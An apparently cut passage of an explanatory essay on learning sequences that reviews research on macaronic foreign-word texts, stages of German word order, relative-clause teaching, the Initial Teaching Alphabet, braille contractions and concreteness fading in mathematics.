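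The program works through each sentence from left to right. At every word, it tries the foreign version, updates the simulated student and keeps the replacement if the test score improves. The student keeps what it has learned when the program moves to the next sentence, so a word that would have been too hard in the first sentence may be acceptable in the tenth.

The researchers tested this on 128 English speakers recruited online. The texts were short encyclopedia articles, and the foreign words came from an invented language, so everyone was a beginner. Participants had to guess the meaning of each foreign word as they read. The researchers compared three kinds of simulated student, and the table gives the results for the one described above.

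| Limit on the rank of the correct word | Words replaced | Foreign words guessed correctly | Correct guesses per 100 words of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 86% | 21.5 |
| 4 | 31% | 74% | 22.9 |
| 8 | 35% | 55% | 19.4 |

A higher limit lets the program replace more words, so the table compares steps of different sizes. Between the second and third rows, the text gained about four foreign words per 100, yet readers understood fewer foreign words in total. Replacing the additional words may have removed clues that readers needed to understand the others. The added words were also harder, because the program replaced many more nouns, verbs and other content words at the highest limit.

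With 31% of the words replaced, these readers had at most 69% coverage, yet they could guess about three-quarters of the foreign words. None of Hu and Nation's readers reached adequate comprehension even at 80%. Guessing words is a different task from understanding a story, but the studies also replaced different kinds of words. Many of the words replaced here were common ones such as "the" and "of", which recur constantly and which English speakers can infer from the grammar. Hu and Nation replaced the rarest words, which carry more of the story. The percentage of unknown words is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless we also know how easy the words are to guess.

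Readers guessed and remembered more words when the program, with its limit at 4, chose which ones to replace than when the same number in each sentence were replaced at random. They correctly guessed 62% of the program's content words and 39% of the random ones. Other participants read the articles without guessing and then took a vocabulary quiz. They remembered 28% of the program's content words and 4% of the random ones. Part of this advantage comes from repetition, because the random texts introduced more than three times as many different content words.

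*Spelling-Aware Construction of Macaronic Texts for Teaching Foreign-Language Vocabulary*, a follow-up by Renduchintala, Koehn and Eisner, used real Spanish and German and let the simulated student recognise similar spellings, such as "Afrika" and "Africa". Beginners read the opening of *Sense and Sensibility* with Spanish words or Kafka's *Metamorphosis* with German ones. The table shows the share of content words they translated exactly.

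| How the program chose words | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 45% | 24% |
| By context | 55% | 63% |
| By context and spelling | 64% | 63% |

Matching words by spelling helped only in Spanish. The program looked for identical runs of three or four letters, and the researchers suspect that related German and English words share too few of them. For example, the program replaced "hundred" with "hundert" but left "mother" in English, even though "Mutter" is fairly easy to recognise.

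The Spanish vocabulary quiz gave a less favourable result. Readers of the text whose Spanish words were chosen by context and spelling correctly translated just over 30 of the 71. The random text contained 106 Spanish words, and its readers knew 40% of the function words (such as "the" and "of") and 29% of the content words, or between 31 and 42 words in total. Choosing the words carefully made the text easier to follow, and readers retained a larger share of its Spanish words, but they don't seem to have learned more words overall. Random replacement may have done better than it did with the invented language because many Spanish words resemble English ones. Both quizzes came straight after reading, so neither study shows which text's readers would remember more words after a month.

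*Broccoli* (2021) describes a system that could spread such learning over a longer period. It inserts foreign words into the web pages and e-books people already read. It uses a language model to estimate which words they can guess and spaced repetition to schedule when each word reappears.

Renduchintala and colleagues' texts keep English word order throughout, so someone could learn every German word in their version of *Metamorphosis* and still be unable to put together a German sentence.

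## Whether language learners can skip a stage of grammar

People who learn German without classes seem to pick up its verb-placement rules in a predictable order. Meisel, Clahsen and Pienemann, in *On Determining Developmental Stages in Natural Second Language Acquisition* (1981), studied that order in conversations with 45 Spanish, Italian and Portuguese workers in Germany who had never had German lessons.

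Manfred Pienemann then asked whether teaching could change the order. In his teachability hypothesis, he proposed that lessons cannot make a learner skip a stage, but that they help when they teach the next one. Distance here is measured in stages.

### The German sequence

Stage 1 consists of single words and memorised phrases. The table shows the later stages, with learners' sentences from *Pienemann's Teachability Hypothesis and Processability Theory and their Implications for Error Correction* (Mielke, 2019).

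| Stage | What the learner does | Example | Word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Puts subject, verb and object in a fixed order | die Kinder spielen mim Ball | the children play with-the ball |
| 3 | Adds an adverb at the front | da Kinder spielen | there children play |
| 4 | Moves the second part of the verb to the end | alle Kinder muss die Pause machen | all children must the break make |
| 5 | Puts the verb before the subject when something else comes first | dann hat sie wieder die Knoch gebringt | then has she again the bone brought |
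| 6 | Puts the verb last in a subordinate clause | er sagte, dass er nach Hause kommt | he said that he to home comes |

A higher stage does not always mean better German. The stage 3 example is wrong because the verb should come second ("da spielen Kinder"), and a learner at stage 2 would not have made that mistake. The stage 5 example has the right word order but two incorrect words. Learners can pass through stage 3 even though no sensible course would teach its pattern.

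### Why each stage might need the one before

Pienemann and Lenzing (2025), in *Processability Theory*, explain the order of the stages by how people build sentences as they speak. A speaker finds a word, identifies it as a noun or a verb, builds a phrase around it, joins the phrases into a sentence and, if necessary, attaches a subordinate clause. Each operation depends on the result of the one before.

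English word endings show the difference. To say "walked", a speaker needs only the verb and its tense. In "two kids", the plural ending must agree with "two", and the speaker can check this within one phrase. In "she runs", the ending must agree with a word in another phrase, so the speaker must already be able to join phrases into a sentence. The theory therefore predicts that learners acquire the three endings in this order.

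In German, learners at stages 2 and 3 only add an adverb to a fixed word order, so they don't have to match separate parts of the sentence. At stage 4, they have to match "muss" with "machen" across the sentence, but "machen" comes at the end, where it is easy to notice and remember. Stage 5 offers no such easy position, because learners have to adjust the middle of the sentence according to what came first. At stage 6, they must also distinguish main clauses from subordinate clauses and use a different word order in each.

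According to the theory, people must rebuild these operations for each new language, even if their native language uses the same word order. Swedish and German both put the verb second. Yet in a 2002 study by Gisela Håkansson and colleagues, German learners of Swedish first used the word order of "then the woman buys chocolate", which is wrong in both languages, and put the verb second only later. This is compatible with German speakers' high scores in the Dutch exam, since a similar native language could speed people through the stages without changing their order. Other linguists think that learners start with the whole grammar of their native language, and the two sides have not agreed on what data would settle the question.

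Progress can also stop partway. A learner of English who says "he at home" can go on to "why he at home?", but has no "is" to move in front of "he" at the next stage. Pienemann and Lenzing describe Bongiovanni, a learner who kept leaving out the equivalent verb. Researchers recorded him 33 times over 93 weeks, and his word order never got beyond stage 3. His case suggests that a simplification can be harmless at first but later leave the learner without something the next stage needs, though a single case cannot show that the missing verb held him back.

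### Teaching ahead of the learner's stage

Pienemann (1984), in *Psychological Constraints on the Teachability of Languages*, reported an experiment with Italian-speaking children who were learning German. The children generally learned a structure from lessons only if they had already reached the stage just before it.

Mielke describes a result that Pienemann published in more detail in 1989. Children at stage 2 and children at stage 4 attended the same lessons on stage 5. All of them mastered the new word order in classwork, but only those who had started at stage 4 used it in natural speech.

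Mielke doesn't give the number of children, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference could be due to chance. The children at stage 4 also knew more German before the lessons began, and may have been quicker learners. They had to advance one stage and the others three, so the comparison doesn't show whether a child at stage 3 could have advanced two.

Later studies that report their numbers had few participants. Kristof Baten taught 18 learners of German a stage 4 use of case, the word forms that show who does what to whom. Case has its own sequence of stages, and these learners were at stages 2 and 3. None of them skipped a stage. In both this study and an earlier one by Nina Spada and Patsy Lightbown, some learners who were ready for the new structure did not acquire it, and some at stage 2 advanced to stage 3 after lessons aimed at stage 4. Teaching too far ahead may therefore help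 people advance one stage, although they might have done so anyway.

Two classroom studies show learners advancing one stage at a time, but neither tests whether they could skip one. Jana Roos gave 12 pupils in Germany two weeks of tasks that called for the English -s ending, as in "she runs", which belongs to stage 5. Eight pupils had already reached that stage. The other four were at stage 4 and used the ending much more after the lessons.

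Bruno Di Biase worked with children learning Italian at three primary schools in Sydney. After more than two years of lessons, they were still at stage 1. They then all took a course that followed the predicted order, but in one group the teacher corrected only the form the class was studying. Weeks later, every child in that group could make adjectives agree with plural nouns, a stage 3 skill, compared with 63% of the others. Both groups followed the same order, so the difference reflects the corrections.

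A 2005 study by Fethi Mansouri and Loretta Duffy came closer to testing the hypothesis directly. One group learned English structures in the predicted order, and another learned them in reverse. Mielke lists the result as support for the hypothesis.

The main counterexample involves only four people. Xian Zhang and James Lantolf reported that English-speaking learners of Chinese went from stage 2 to stage 4 without producing the stage 3 structure. Pienemann replied that speakers of Chinese can do without that structure, so the learners may have been able to use it but had no need to. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a skipped stage and an unused one look the same in recordings of speech.

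Pienemann and Lenzing, leading proponents of the theory, conclude that the vast majority of studies support the claim that learners can't skip stages. But even they describe the evidence that teaching the next stage helps as mixed. They stress that, under the hypothesis, a learner who is ready will not necessarily advance. The hypothesis is therefore more useful to teachers for deciding what to leave for later than for deciding what will work now.

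### Teaching the harder structure first

Research on relative clauses points in the other direction. In "the girl who was sick went home", the relative clause "who was sick" identifies the girl. In 1977, Edward Keenan and Bernard Comrie compared such clauses across languages and ranked them by the role the linking word plays in the clause. Their ranking, called the accessibility hierarchy, runs from easiest to hardest: subjects (like "who" in this example), direct objects, indirect objects, objects of prepositions, possessives and objects of comparison. A language that allows one type generally allows all the easier types too.

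Learners also tend to acquire the easier types first. But if a harder type implies the easier ones, a learner taught the harder type might be able to infer them. A learner taught only the easiest type would have no basis for inferring the harder ones.

Susan Gass tested this prediction in an experiment published in 1982. One group of English learners studied only subject clauses, and another studied only clauses such as "the book that John was talking about", in which the linking word is the object of a preposition. Before and after the lessons, both groups judged whether sentences were grammatical. *Second Language Instruction Does Make a Difference* (Doughty, 1991) reports that the second group improved more on most types of clause. They improved by 30% on subject clauses, which they had not studied, compared with 40% for the first group. The first group improved only on subject clauses.

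Bell, Eckman and Nelson (1988), in *On the Generalization of Relative Clause Instruction in the Acquisition of English*, likewise concluded that learning spreads mainly from harder types of relative clause to easier ones. A group that took the same tests but had no lessons on relative clauses did not improve, so familiarity with the tests is unlikely to explain the gains.

*The Generalization of Instruction on Genitive Relative Clause* (2006) describes a similar experiment on clauses with "whose". Japanese learners of English formed four groups with similar scores on a general English test and a pre-test. Three groups each studied a different type of clause, and the fourth was the control. Learning again spread from harder types to easier ones, but not from easier types to harder ones.

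In a more detailed experiment, Doughty randomly assigned 20 students on an intensive English course in Philadelphia to three groups. For ten days, they used a computer to read stories in which every sentence contained a relative clause of the preposition type. Eight students saw explanations of the meaning, with the key parts of the clause highlighted. Six saw grammatical rules and an animation that took each sentence apart and put it back together. The other six only read the sentences. The table shows each group's average gain in points on combined written and oral tests.

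| Type of clause | Example | Meaning and highlighting | Rules and animation | Reading only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The girl who was sick went home | 12 | 21 | 8 |
| Direct object | The girl who I saw was pretty | 30 | 32 | 11 |
| Indirect object | The girl who I gave the present to was absent | 36 | 24 | 16 |
| Object of a preposition (taught) | I found the book that John was talking about | 40 | 32 | 13 |
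| Possessive | I know the girl whose father died | 24 | 16 | 10 |
| Object of a comparison | The person who John is taller than is Mary | 26 | 25 | 19 |

Both taught groups gained about twice as much overall as the group that only read. They improved on direct and indirect objects without any lessons on them, so one larger step seems to have covered several smaller ones. Gains on subject clauses were smaller, partly because 14 of the 20 students had mastered this type before the experiment.

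The students also improved on possessives and comparisons, which are harder than the type they studied. The hierarchy does not explain this, because knowing an easier type does not imply knowing a harder one. They may have learned something more general about how to join clauses. Doughty had no group that studied an easier type, so the experiment cannot show that starting with a harder one was better. The evidence for that comes from the other studies. Doughty also could not test the students again months later, because many had left the country.

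### Whether the findings conflict

In the sequences for both German word order and relative clauses, a harder structure requires everything an easier one does, so anyone who masters the harder one has also learned what the easier one requires. The disagreement is about whether a learner can acquire all the missing parts at once.

Doughty argues that learners can skip a stage with relative clauses because the types have so much in common. In all of them, the speaker replaces a repeated noun with a word such as "who", moves that word to the front of the clause if necessary, and places the clause next to the noun it describes. The large step is combining two separate sentences into one with a clause inside it, and a learner who can do this has little left to learn for any of the types. By contrast, in Pienemann's account, each stage of German word order adds a new operation that depends on the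 earlier ones, so a lesson on the last operation cannot teach the others.

The learners also started at different levels. Doughty chose students who seemed ready for relative clauses. In a preliminary test, students in the lowest classes could not follow the task and most in the two highest already knew the structure, so the participants came from the classes in between. Pienemann's children at stage 2 were much further from what they were being taught. Both results would make sense if starting with a harder structure helps only learners who are ready for the family it belongs to. But Doughty judged readiness mainly by class level, which is a much rougher measure than Pienemann's stages.

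The choice of test may matter even more. Pienemann's children at stage 2 did well in classwork, so anyone who scored only their exercises would have concluded that they had skipped two stages. Gass's learners judged written sentences, and nobody knows whether they would have used the new clauses in conversation. Doughty's oral test came closer to normal speech, because students had to describe people in pictures. But the examiner prompted students who did not produce a relative clause, sometimes by supplying its first words. The published gains also combine oral and written scores.

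The two lines of research also measure success differently. Under Pienemann's later rules, a learner counts as having acquired a word order after using it at least three times with different words in spontaneous speech, even if the learner still gets it wrong elsewhere. The relative-clause experiments measured the increase in correct answers. A learner could improve on one measure and not on the other.

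Learners can also pass a test of understanding without knowing the grammar it is meant to test. Anke Lenzing studied how 82 pupils aged 10 to 15 understood English passive sentences. Pupils at lower stages understood sentences like "the cat is fed by the woman", whose meaning they could guess from what usually happens. Only more advanced pupils reliably understood sentences like "Santa Claus is followed by the pirate", where they had to rely on the grammar.

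The right test depends on what the learner needs to do. In conversation, people have to choose the word order within moments, and Pienemann's stages describe this ability. Someone reading a page of algebra can stop and work through the rules, so success in exercises may be enough. Skipping a stage may therefore be easier in a written notation than in speech, but these studies don't test that. To test skipping directly in language, researchers would teach the preposition type to people who cannot yet produce any relative clauses, then record them in conversation weeks later. Laboratory experiments on teaching order can control more tightly for what learners already know by using invented rules.

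## The Initial Teaching Alphabet and other temporary writing systems

English has at least seven spellings for the vowel sound in I, my, night, like, buy, eye and die. In the early 1960s, some British schools began teaching beginners to read in the Initial Teaching Alphabet (i.t.a.) to spare them this confusion. The i.t.a. has 44 characters, close to one for each sound of English. The children moved on to ordinary spelling after about 18 months to two years.

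Children who learned i.t.a. later had to give up some of its letters and many of its spellings, while learners of German word order keep using what they learned at earlier stages. The alphabet was therefore worthwhile only if it made the rest of learning to read considerably easier.

Sir James Pitman, a Conservative MP whose grandfather invented a shorthand system, designed the alphabet for beginners only. Time magazine introduced it as "a nue wae too lern too reed and riet". By 1966, nearly 1,800 schools in England were using it.

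### Letters designed for the changeover

The psychologist John Downing directed the British research on i.t.a. at the University of London. His *Methodological Problems in Research on Simplified Alphabets and Regularized Writing-Systems* counts 24 ordinary lower-case letters in the alphabet (all except q and x) and 20 new characters, many of which look like two familiar letters joined together. Pitman believed that practised readers glance mainly at the upper outline of a word, which he called its "top coastline", and he tried to keep that outline much the same in i.t.a. as in ordinary spelling. He also kept some irregularities of ordinary spelling, such as doubled letters and the choice between c, k and ck.

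| Ordinary spelling | i.t.a. spelling |
|---|---|
| milk | milk |
| tree | tree, with the two e's joined |
| hope | hœp |
| hate | hæt |
| night | niet, with the i and e joined |
| said | sed |
| work | wurk |

Most of these examples come from a journal issue by the Simplified Spelling Society (2000), a group that campaigns for spelling reform. The issue includes Christopher Upward's summary of Downing's 1967 book evaluating the alphabet, as well as a talk by Downing.

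### Downing's first experiment

The first experiment began in 1961. About 660 children learned to read in i.t.a. and another 660 in ordinary spelling, mostly at different schools that the researchers had matched for organisation and social background. Both groups used the same series of reading books, *Janet and John*, printed in the alphabet they were learning. Teachers decided when each i.t.a. child was ready to switch to ordinary spelling.

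At first, each group also took its tests in its own alphabet. On a test of single words, the i.t.a. children averaged 18% after one year and the others 7%. After 18 months, the averages were 34% and 15%. The i.t.a. children also read passages more accurately, but hardly any faster. They wrote nearly 50% more and used a wider vocabulary, probably because they could spell words they had never seen in print.

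When children taught with the Initial Teaching Alphabet took the tests in ordinary spelling, their scores fell to about the level of the children who had used ordinary spelling from the start. This happened even if they had switched to ordinary spelling four months earlier. Later, they scored higher than the other group. The table shows the share of children in each group who scored below a chosen mark on tests in ordinary spelling.

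| Test | Time at school | Learned in i.t.a. | Learned in ordinary spelling | Children per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading accuracy | 19 months | 41.0% | 42.0% | 457 |
| Reading accuracy | 34 months | 9.8% | 17.5% | 194 |
| Comprehension | 19 months | 50.8% | 56.0% | 457 |
| Comprehension | 34 months | 14.0% | 24.8% | 194 |
| Comprehension (different test) | 5 years | 10.9% | 20.6% | 92 |
| Spelling | 30 months | 17.4% | 24.9% | 374 |
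| Spelling | 42 months | 3.9% | 13.7% | 102 |
| Spelling (different test) | 5 years | 39.1% | 58.7% | 92 |

The later results cover only a small part of the original sample, and the children still available after five years may not have been typical. Counting the children who score below a cutoff can also make a modest difference look large, as it did in the studies of unknown words. At the end of the third year, the average reading age in the i.t.a. group was 8 years 9 months, five months ahead of the other group.

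### What went wrong at the changeover

Downing examined which words the children misread after the changeover. A word's outline mattered much less than Pitman had expected. Most errors came from letters that no longer stood for the sounds the children had learned, especially in words with long vowels or silent letters, such as "road", "people" and "island".

Some errors clearly came from interference. The i.t.a. spelling of "show" looks like the ordinary spelling of "shoe", so a child who saw "shoe" in an ordinary book was likely to read it as "show". Children who had learned "wurk" often confused "work" with "walk". Pitman had made the two notations look alike to help children switch to ordinary spelling, but in words like "shoe" the resemblance misled them.

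Downing found no evidence that the special characters helped. He proposed a simpler system that would use only ordinary letters and give each sound its most common spelling. Teachers could then introduce the other spellings one sound at a time, whereas children leaving i.t.a. met every irregularity of English at once.

It is less clear when children should switch from i.t.a. to standard spelling. Fergus McBride, who studied the changeover in Edinburgh, found that only children who already read i.t.a. very fluently switched easily. In Downing's second experiment, however, teachers waited longer to switch children than in the first, and the results were worse. Upward's summary suggests that i.t.a. habits may have become too ingrained, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

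### Less favourable results

The second experiment began in 1963 and addressed a weakness of the first, in which different teachers had taught the two groups. In 16 schools, the same teacher taught reading to one class in i.t.a. and another in ordinary spelling. Each group had about 550 children. The i.t.a. classes again made faster progress at first, but the difference was often not statistically significant. On tests in ordinary spelling, they were slightly behind in the middle of the second year, ahead by the end of it, and behind again at the end of the third.

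The loss of the advantage suggests that differences between teachers contributed to the first result. But teachers in the second experiment disliked dividing their time between two classes and did not always divide it equally, and the researchers had to exclude several schools that didn't keep to the conditions.

American studies mostly found no difference either. Edward Fry, who had devised a rival system of marks added to ordinary letters, listed six comparisons of reading in ordinary spelling after one year. Only one found a significant advantage for i.t.a. Downing objected that fewer than half of the i.t.a. children in Fry's own study had formally switched to ordinary spelling by the time they took the test, after only 140 days of lessons. Even so, they did about as well as children who had practised ordinary spelling throughout, which suggests that much of what they learned in i.t.a.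 transferred. But Fry reported that the groups were still level after two years, and Terence Swales found no difference after three years in an English study, so these results give no evidence that i.t.a. had a lasting advantage.

### Warburton and Southgate's review

The Schools Council, which was responsible for curriculum research in England and Wales, commissioned an independent review from Frank Warburton and Vera Southgate. For their 1969 report, they examined existing research and interviewed several hundred people, including teachers, advisers and parents. The education minister Alice Bacon told Parliament that they had found that most children learned to read earlier, faster and more easily with i.t.a., but that children who had started with ordinary spelling had roughly caught up after about three years (Hansard, 1969).

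In extracts from the review published by Spelling Progress Bulletin (1969), a magazine for spelling reformers, none of the interviewed teachers who had watched children change over reported that they had difficulties, and teachers said many children hardly noticed the difference. But Downing's tests had found a setback at the changeover that lasted about six months.

Both could be right. Teachers often gave children books at or slightly below the level of their last i.t.a. books, and in a familiar or easy book a child can guess many words from the story, which isn't possible with a list of single words. The teachers' reports are good evidence that children could carry on reading with suitable books, but they don't show that the children could read ordinary spelling as well as they had read i.t.a.

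Warburton and Southgate also found no sign that i.t.a. had harmed later spelling. They concluded that it seemed to be the best way to learn to read ordinary spelling, even though they thought the advantage had gone by about the age of eight. They reasoned that i.t.a. had never been promoted as a way to produce better readers in the long run, and that children who read sooner, with less frustration, had already benefited. *A language for life* (Department of Education and Science, 1975) reviewed the same evidence, but its committee could not agree on the value of i.t.a. By then, only 10% of the schools with infant classes in the report's survey were using it.

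### Enthusiasm, books and memories

Schools volunteered to try i.t.a., so their teachers may have been unusually keen. Downing tried to allow for this by also providing workshops and visiting speakers for teachers in the comparison group. Their pupils did no better than the previous year's, which suggests that extra attention alone did not raise scores. But these teachers weren't using a new alphabet, so the result doesn't rule out the possibility that the i.t.a. teachers' belief in theirs helped their pupils.

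Differences in the books are a weaker explanation for the British results. Both groups in the first experiment used the same reading series, and the i.t.a. classes had fewer other books, which should have held them back. In Fry's study, the i.t.a. classes used a different series with more emphasis on letter sounds, so nobody can separate the effect of the alphabet from that of the books. Warburton and Southgate noticed that the most spectacular results came in the first year, when i.t.a. books were scarcest. They suggested that the teachers' drive might have mattered more than the books.

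The alphabet now has a poor reputation. A July 2025 *Guardian* article, whose headline blamed the alphabet for leaving thousands of children unable to spell, reports that children often never quite made the promised "seamless" transition. In *Recalling a reading initiative that went awry*, a collection of readers' letters in the *Guardian*, a former trainee teacher remembers London parents who wanted to help their children but could not read the alphabet.

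Such memories can reveal problems that reading tests miss, such as parents' exclusion from their children's schoolwork. Some former pupils also link lifelong difficulties with spelling to i.t.a., but their accounts cannot show how common those difficulties are or whether i.t.a. caused them. People who switched easily to standard spelling have less reason to write to a newspaper, and many people who never saw i.t.a. also spell badly. So many schools used i.t.a. that thousands of their former pupils would be poor spellers even if the alphabet had no effect.

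Downing's five-year results showed better spelling on average, but i.t.a. could still have helped most children and harmed a minority. Downing recommended following the pupils for ten years, but his research unit closed for lack of money before his evaluation appeared.

### Braille with and without contractions

Teachers of blind children face a similar choice. In uncontracted braille, each letter of a word has its own pattern of raised dots. Contracted braille adds shorter forms for common words and groups of letters. For example, the letter b standing alone means "but". Most braille books for experienced readers use contractions, so a child who starts without them has to learn them later.

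The slides of the *Alphabetic Braille and Contracted Braille Study* (2025), known as the ABC Braille Study, describe research that followed young braille readers in special and local schools from 2002 to 2007. Teachers and parents chose whether each child would start with alphabetic or contracted braille. The researchers tested reading, vocabulary and spelling, collected writing samples, and conducted interviews and observations.

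*Acquisition of literacy skills by young children who are blind* (Emerson, Holbrook and D'Andrea, 2009) reported that children who learned more braille contractions earlier did better in vocabulary, decoding (working out written words) and comprehension. All the children did well in spelling, so learning contractions early does not seem to have stopped them from learning full spellings. Paths to Literacy's *ABC Braille Study for Teachers Revised* (2022) adds that most of the children, none of whom had another disability, matched their sighted peers in vocabulary and reading comprehension.

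The children were not randomly assigned, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Teachers may have introduced contractions faster to children who were already learning quickly. Better teaching is another possible explanation. Emerson, Sitar and colleagues found in *The effect of consistent structured reading instruction on high and low literacy* that consistent, structured reading lessons most clearly distinguished high achievers from low achievers. The two groups did not differ in their families' attitudes to reading or in their time with a specialist teacher, which makes these factors less likely explanations.

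Starting with contractions might still help, because a child who begins with uncontracted braille practises "but" as three letters until it becomes familiar, and then has to learn to recognise a single b as the same word. The same happens with many of the most common words in English. A child who starts with contractions learns only the final form of each word. The uncontracted stage also saves less than i.t.a. does, because its letters are regular braille letters that every child has to learn anyway.

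### The cost of leaving a temporary notation

We can compare the two routes by how long each takes to reach the same reading level. Let D be the time a child needs to reach that level directly in the final notation, and T the time needed to reach it in the temporary one. Let L be the extra time the child needs to get back to that level after changing over. The temporary stage saves time only if

D − T > L

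The left side is what the temporary notation saves, and the right side is the cost of leaving it.

In Downing's figures, children who learned in ordinary spelling needed 18 months to average 15% on the word test. The i.t.a. group averaged 18% by 12 months, so i.t.a. had saved them at least six months. Downing put the setback at about six months, so the saving and the setback were roughly equal, which fits the similar scores of the two groups after 19 months. But 15% is a low level of reading, and most children changed over later, when the saving may have been larger. The length of the setback is also uncertain, because Upward's summary indicates that the children did not fully overcome it until the end of the third year.

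After three years, the i.t.a. children were five months ahead in Downing's first experiment and slightly behind in the second, and Warburton and Southgate judged the groups about equal. On this evidence, the benefit of i.t.a. sometimes outweighed the difficulty of switching to ordinary spelling, but schools could not count on a lasting gain. A school that valued an earlier and happier start could still reasonably choose i.t.a., since the inequality does not include that benefit.

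It also leaves out some problems. Eye (2005), a design magazine, points out that children changed over at different ages, so teachers had to handle two writing systems in the same classroom. Children who moved to another school might have to start again.

The ABC Braille Study does not report the times needed for the same calculation. If learning contractions early caused the better results, then starting with uncontracted braille helped these children less than the later switch to contracted braille set them back.

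Moving to a second notation is much easier when learners can keep using the first. Japanese children start with kana, 48 characters that each represent a syllable, and then gradually learn kanji, which represent units of meaning. According to the Department of Education and Science, using the two systems together does not seem to hold children back. Adult texts combine kanji with kana, so children never have to abandon the characters they learned first. Some mathematics teachers likewise phase out concrete objects gradually, and some programming languages for beginners introduce the final notation in levels.

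## From concrete objects to mathematical symbols

Concreteness fading is a way of teaching a principle first with physical objects, then with simplified pictures, and finally with symbols. To teach the number two, for example, a teacher might show a child two apples, then a drawing of two apples, and then the numeral 2.

The psychologist Jerome Bruner proposed this order in 1966. He called the stages enactive, iconic and symbolic, because the learner first acts on objects, then looks at images, and then uses notation. In *“Concreteness fading” promotes transfer of mathematical knowledge*, McNeil and Fyfe (2012) summarise one of his reasons, which is that learners who have only worked with symbols have no images in memory to fall back on when they forget a rule or meet a problem that it doesn't quite fit. But learners eventually have to give up the objects and pictures, as with the Initial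 Teaching Alphabet, so these aids have to help more than giving them up sets learners back.

### One equation in three stages

The answer to 3 + 2 = 4 + __ is 1. A child who still reads the equals sign as an instruction to add will write 5 or 9.

In a 2015 study, Emily Fyfe, Nicole McNeil and Stephanie Borjas taught children to solve equations of this kind. Fyfe and Nathan (2018) describe the study in *Making “Concreteness Fading” More Concrete as a Theory of Instruction*. The first stage was a sharing game with a monkey puppet and a frog puppet. The table shows how such a lesson could present this equation.

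| Stage | What the child works with | What the child does |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The monkey has a pile of 3 counters and a pile of 2; the frog has a pile of 4 and an empty space | Puts 1 counter in the space, so that both have the same number |
| Pictures | A worksheet with drawings of the monkey, the frog and their counters | Draws 1 counter |
| Symbols | 3 + 2 = 4 + __ | Writes 1 |

The puppet game has no equals sign, so the child can't misread it. By the time the sign appears, the child has solved the problem by making two amounts equal and can attach that meaning to the sign. When the children in the study moved from the puppets to paper, the researchers told them they would do the same problem again, this time with pictures.

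Fyfe and Nathan want learners to see the three forms as one problem that changes its appearance. They compare this to a 1997 experiment by Judy DeLoache and colleagues with children aged two and a half. The children watched an adult hide a toy dog in a room, and then had to find a smaller dog in the same place in a scale model. Most children of this age find it hard to use one room as a symbol for another. The children did much better when the researchers convinced them that a machine had shrunk the room, even though they searched the same model.

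### Comparisons that isolate the order

Fyfe, McNeil and Borjas tested whether order matters by giving two groups the same materials in opposite orders. One group went from objects to worksheets to equations, and another went from equations to worksheets to objects. The first group solved more transfer problems, which required applying what they had learned in a new way. Both groups had seen all three forms, so variety alone cannot explain the difference. But the second group also had a longer gap between working with equations and taking the test, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

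According to Learning and the Brain's *Concrete + Abstract = Math Learning*, the group in the study that worked only with symbols did worse on the early practice problems, and the group that worked only with objects had the lowest transfer scores. The fading group did well on both. These comparisons suggest that combining objects and symbols works better than using either alone, but they don't show whether the order matters, because the fading group also saw more forms than the other two groups.

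Robert Goldstone and Ji Son found a similar effect of order in 2005, with only two stages. Their students learned a scientific principle from a computer simulation of ants looking for food. Those who saw realistic ants and then black dots did better on transfer than those who saw the dots first or saw only one version. But the dots were still pictures of ants, and the program labelled them as ants. Mathematical symbols rarely resemble what they stand for, so the step from pictures to symbols is usually larger.

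### The case for starting with symbols

Many mathematics teachers prefer to introduce a topic with symbols because they think symbols contain no distractions. An experiment by Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler, published in *Science* in 2008, seemed to show they were right. A *New York Times* columnist took it as a reason to keep concrete examples, such as apples and locomotives, out of mathematics lessons.

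The students in the experiment learned a system of three elements in which combining any two gives one of the three. If we call the elements 0, 1 and 2, the rule is to add them and subtract 3 whenever the total reaches 3 or more:

1 + 1 = 2  1 + 2 = 0  2 + 2 = 1

Adding 0 changes nothing, and the order of the two elements makes no difference. Mathematicians call this a group of order 3.

The students never saw these numbers. One group learned the rules with three arbitrary shapes and was asked to imagine that an archaeologist had found them in the records of an ancient civilisation. The other group learned them with pictures of measuring cups that were one-third full, two-thirds full or completely full. This group had to combine two cups and work out how much was left over. For example, two cups each two-thirds full hold four-thirds in total, which fills one container and leaves a third.

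Both groups then took a test about a children's game with everyday objects, such as a vase. The researchers told them the game followed the rules they had just learned and gave some examples, but did not teach the game's rules directly. The two groups had learned their own versions about equally well, scoring 80% with the shapes and 76% with the cups. On the game, the shapes group scored 76% and the cups group 44%.

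In another of Kaminski's experiments, students who learned with the cups and then with the shapes also did worse on the game than students who learned only with the shapes. The researchers told the first group that both systems worked the same way but never showed them which cup corresponded to which shape, so the time they spent on the cups may have been of little use.

### Whether the test favoured the shapes

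M. G. Jones objected in 2009 that the game was another version of the shapes task. The cups show quantities, so students can use ordinary arithmetic to work out what will be left over. This doesn't help with a vase, which represents no quantity. But the students who had learned with shapes had already practised combining arbitrary symbols by rule.

Dirk De Bock and colleagues tested this objection in 2011 with 105 Belgian students. They kept Kaminski's materials and added a second test, in which the three elements were portions of pizza. Trninic, Kapur and Sinha report the scores in *The Disappearing “Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math”*. Each figure in the table comes from a separate group of 23 to 30 students.

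| Learned with | Test with arbitrary objects | Test with pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 75% | 73% |
| Cups | 50% | 84% |

The first column closely matches Kaminski's result, and the second reverses it. Students who learned with cups were better prepared for a test about quantities, as Jones's objection implies. But students who learned with shapes did about equally well on both tests, so a teacher who didn't know where students would need the rules might reasonably prefer the shapes.

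Trninic and colleagues then noticed a problem with the cups. In Kaminski's version, a full cup stands for 0. Combining a third and two-thirds gives a full cup, as in everyday arithmetic, but combining two full cups also gives one full cup. In the underlying system, 1 + 2 = 0, so the picture encourages the habit of everyday arithmetic that the student needs to give up. The researchers replaced the full cup with an empty one, so that a third and two-thirds leave nothing. They also described every version as a children's game. In the original, the cups group had to imagine working for a detergent company, a story much less like the test than the one about the archaeologist.

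Seventy-six Swiss students learned with either the shapes or the revised cups. They all then took three tests, one of which used the numbers 0 to 4 in a larger system of the same kind, where 4 + 2 = 1.

| Learned with | What they had been taught | Arbitrary objects | Tennis balls | Numbers 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 70% | 78% | 90% | 70% |
| Revised cups | 95% | 73% | 95% | 78% |

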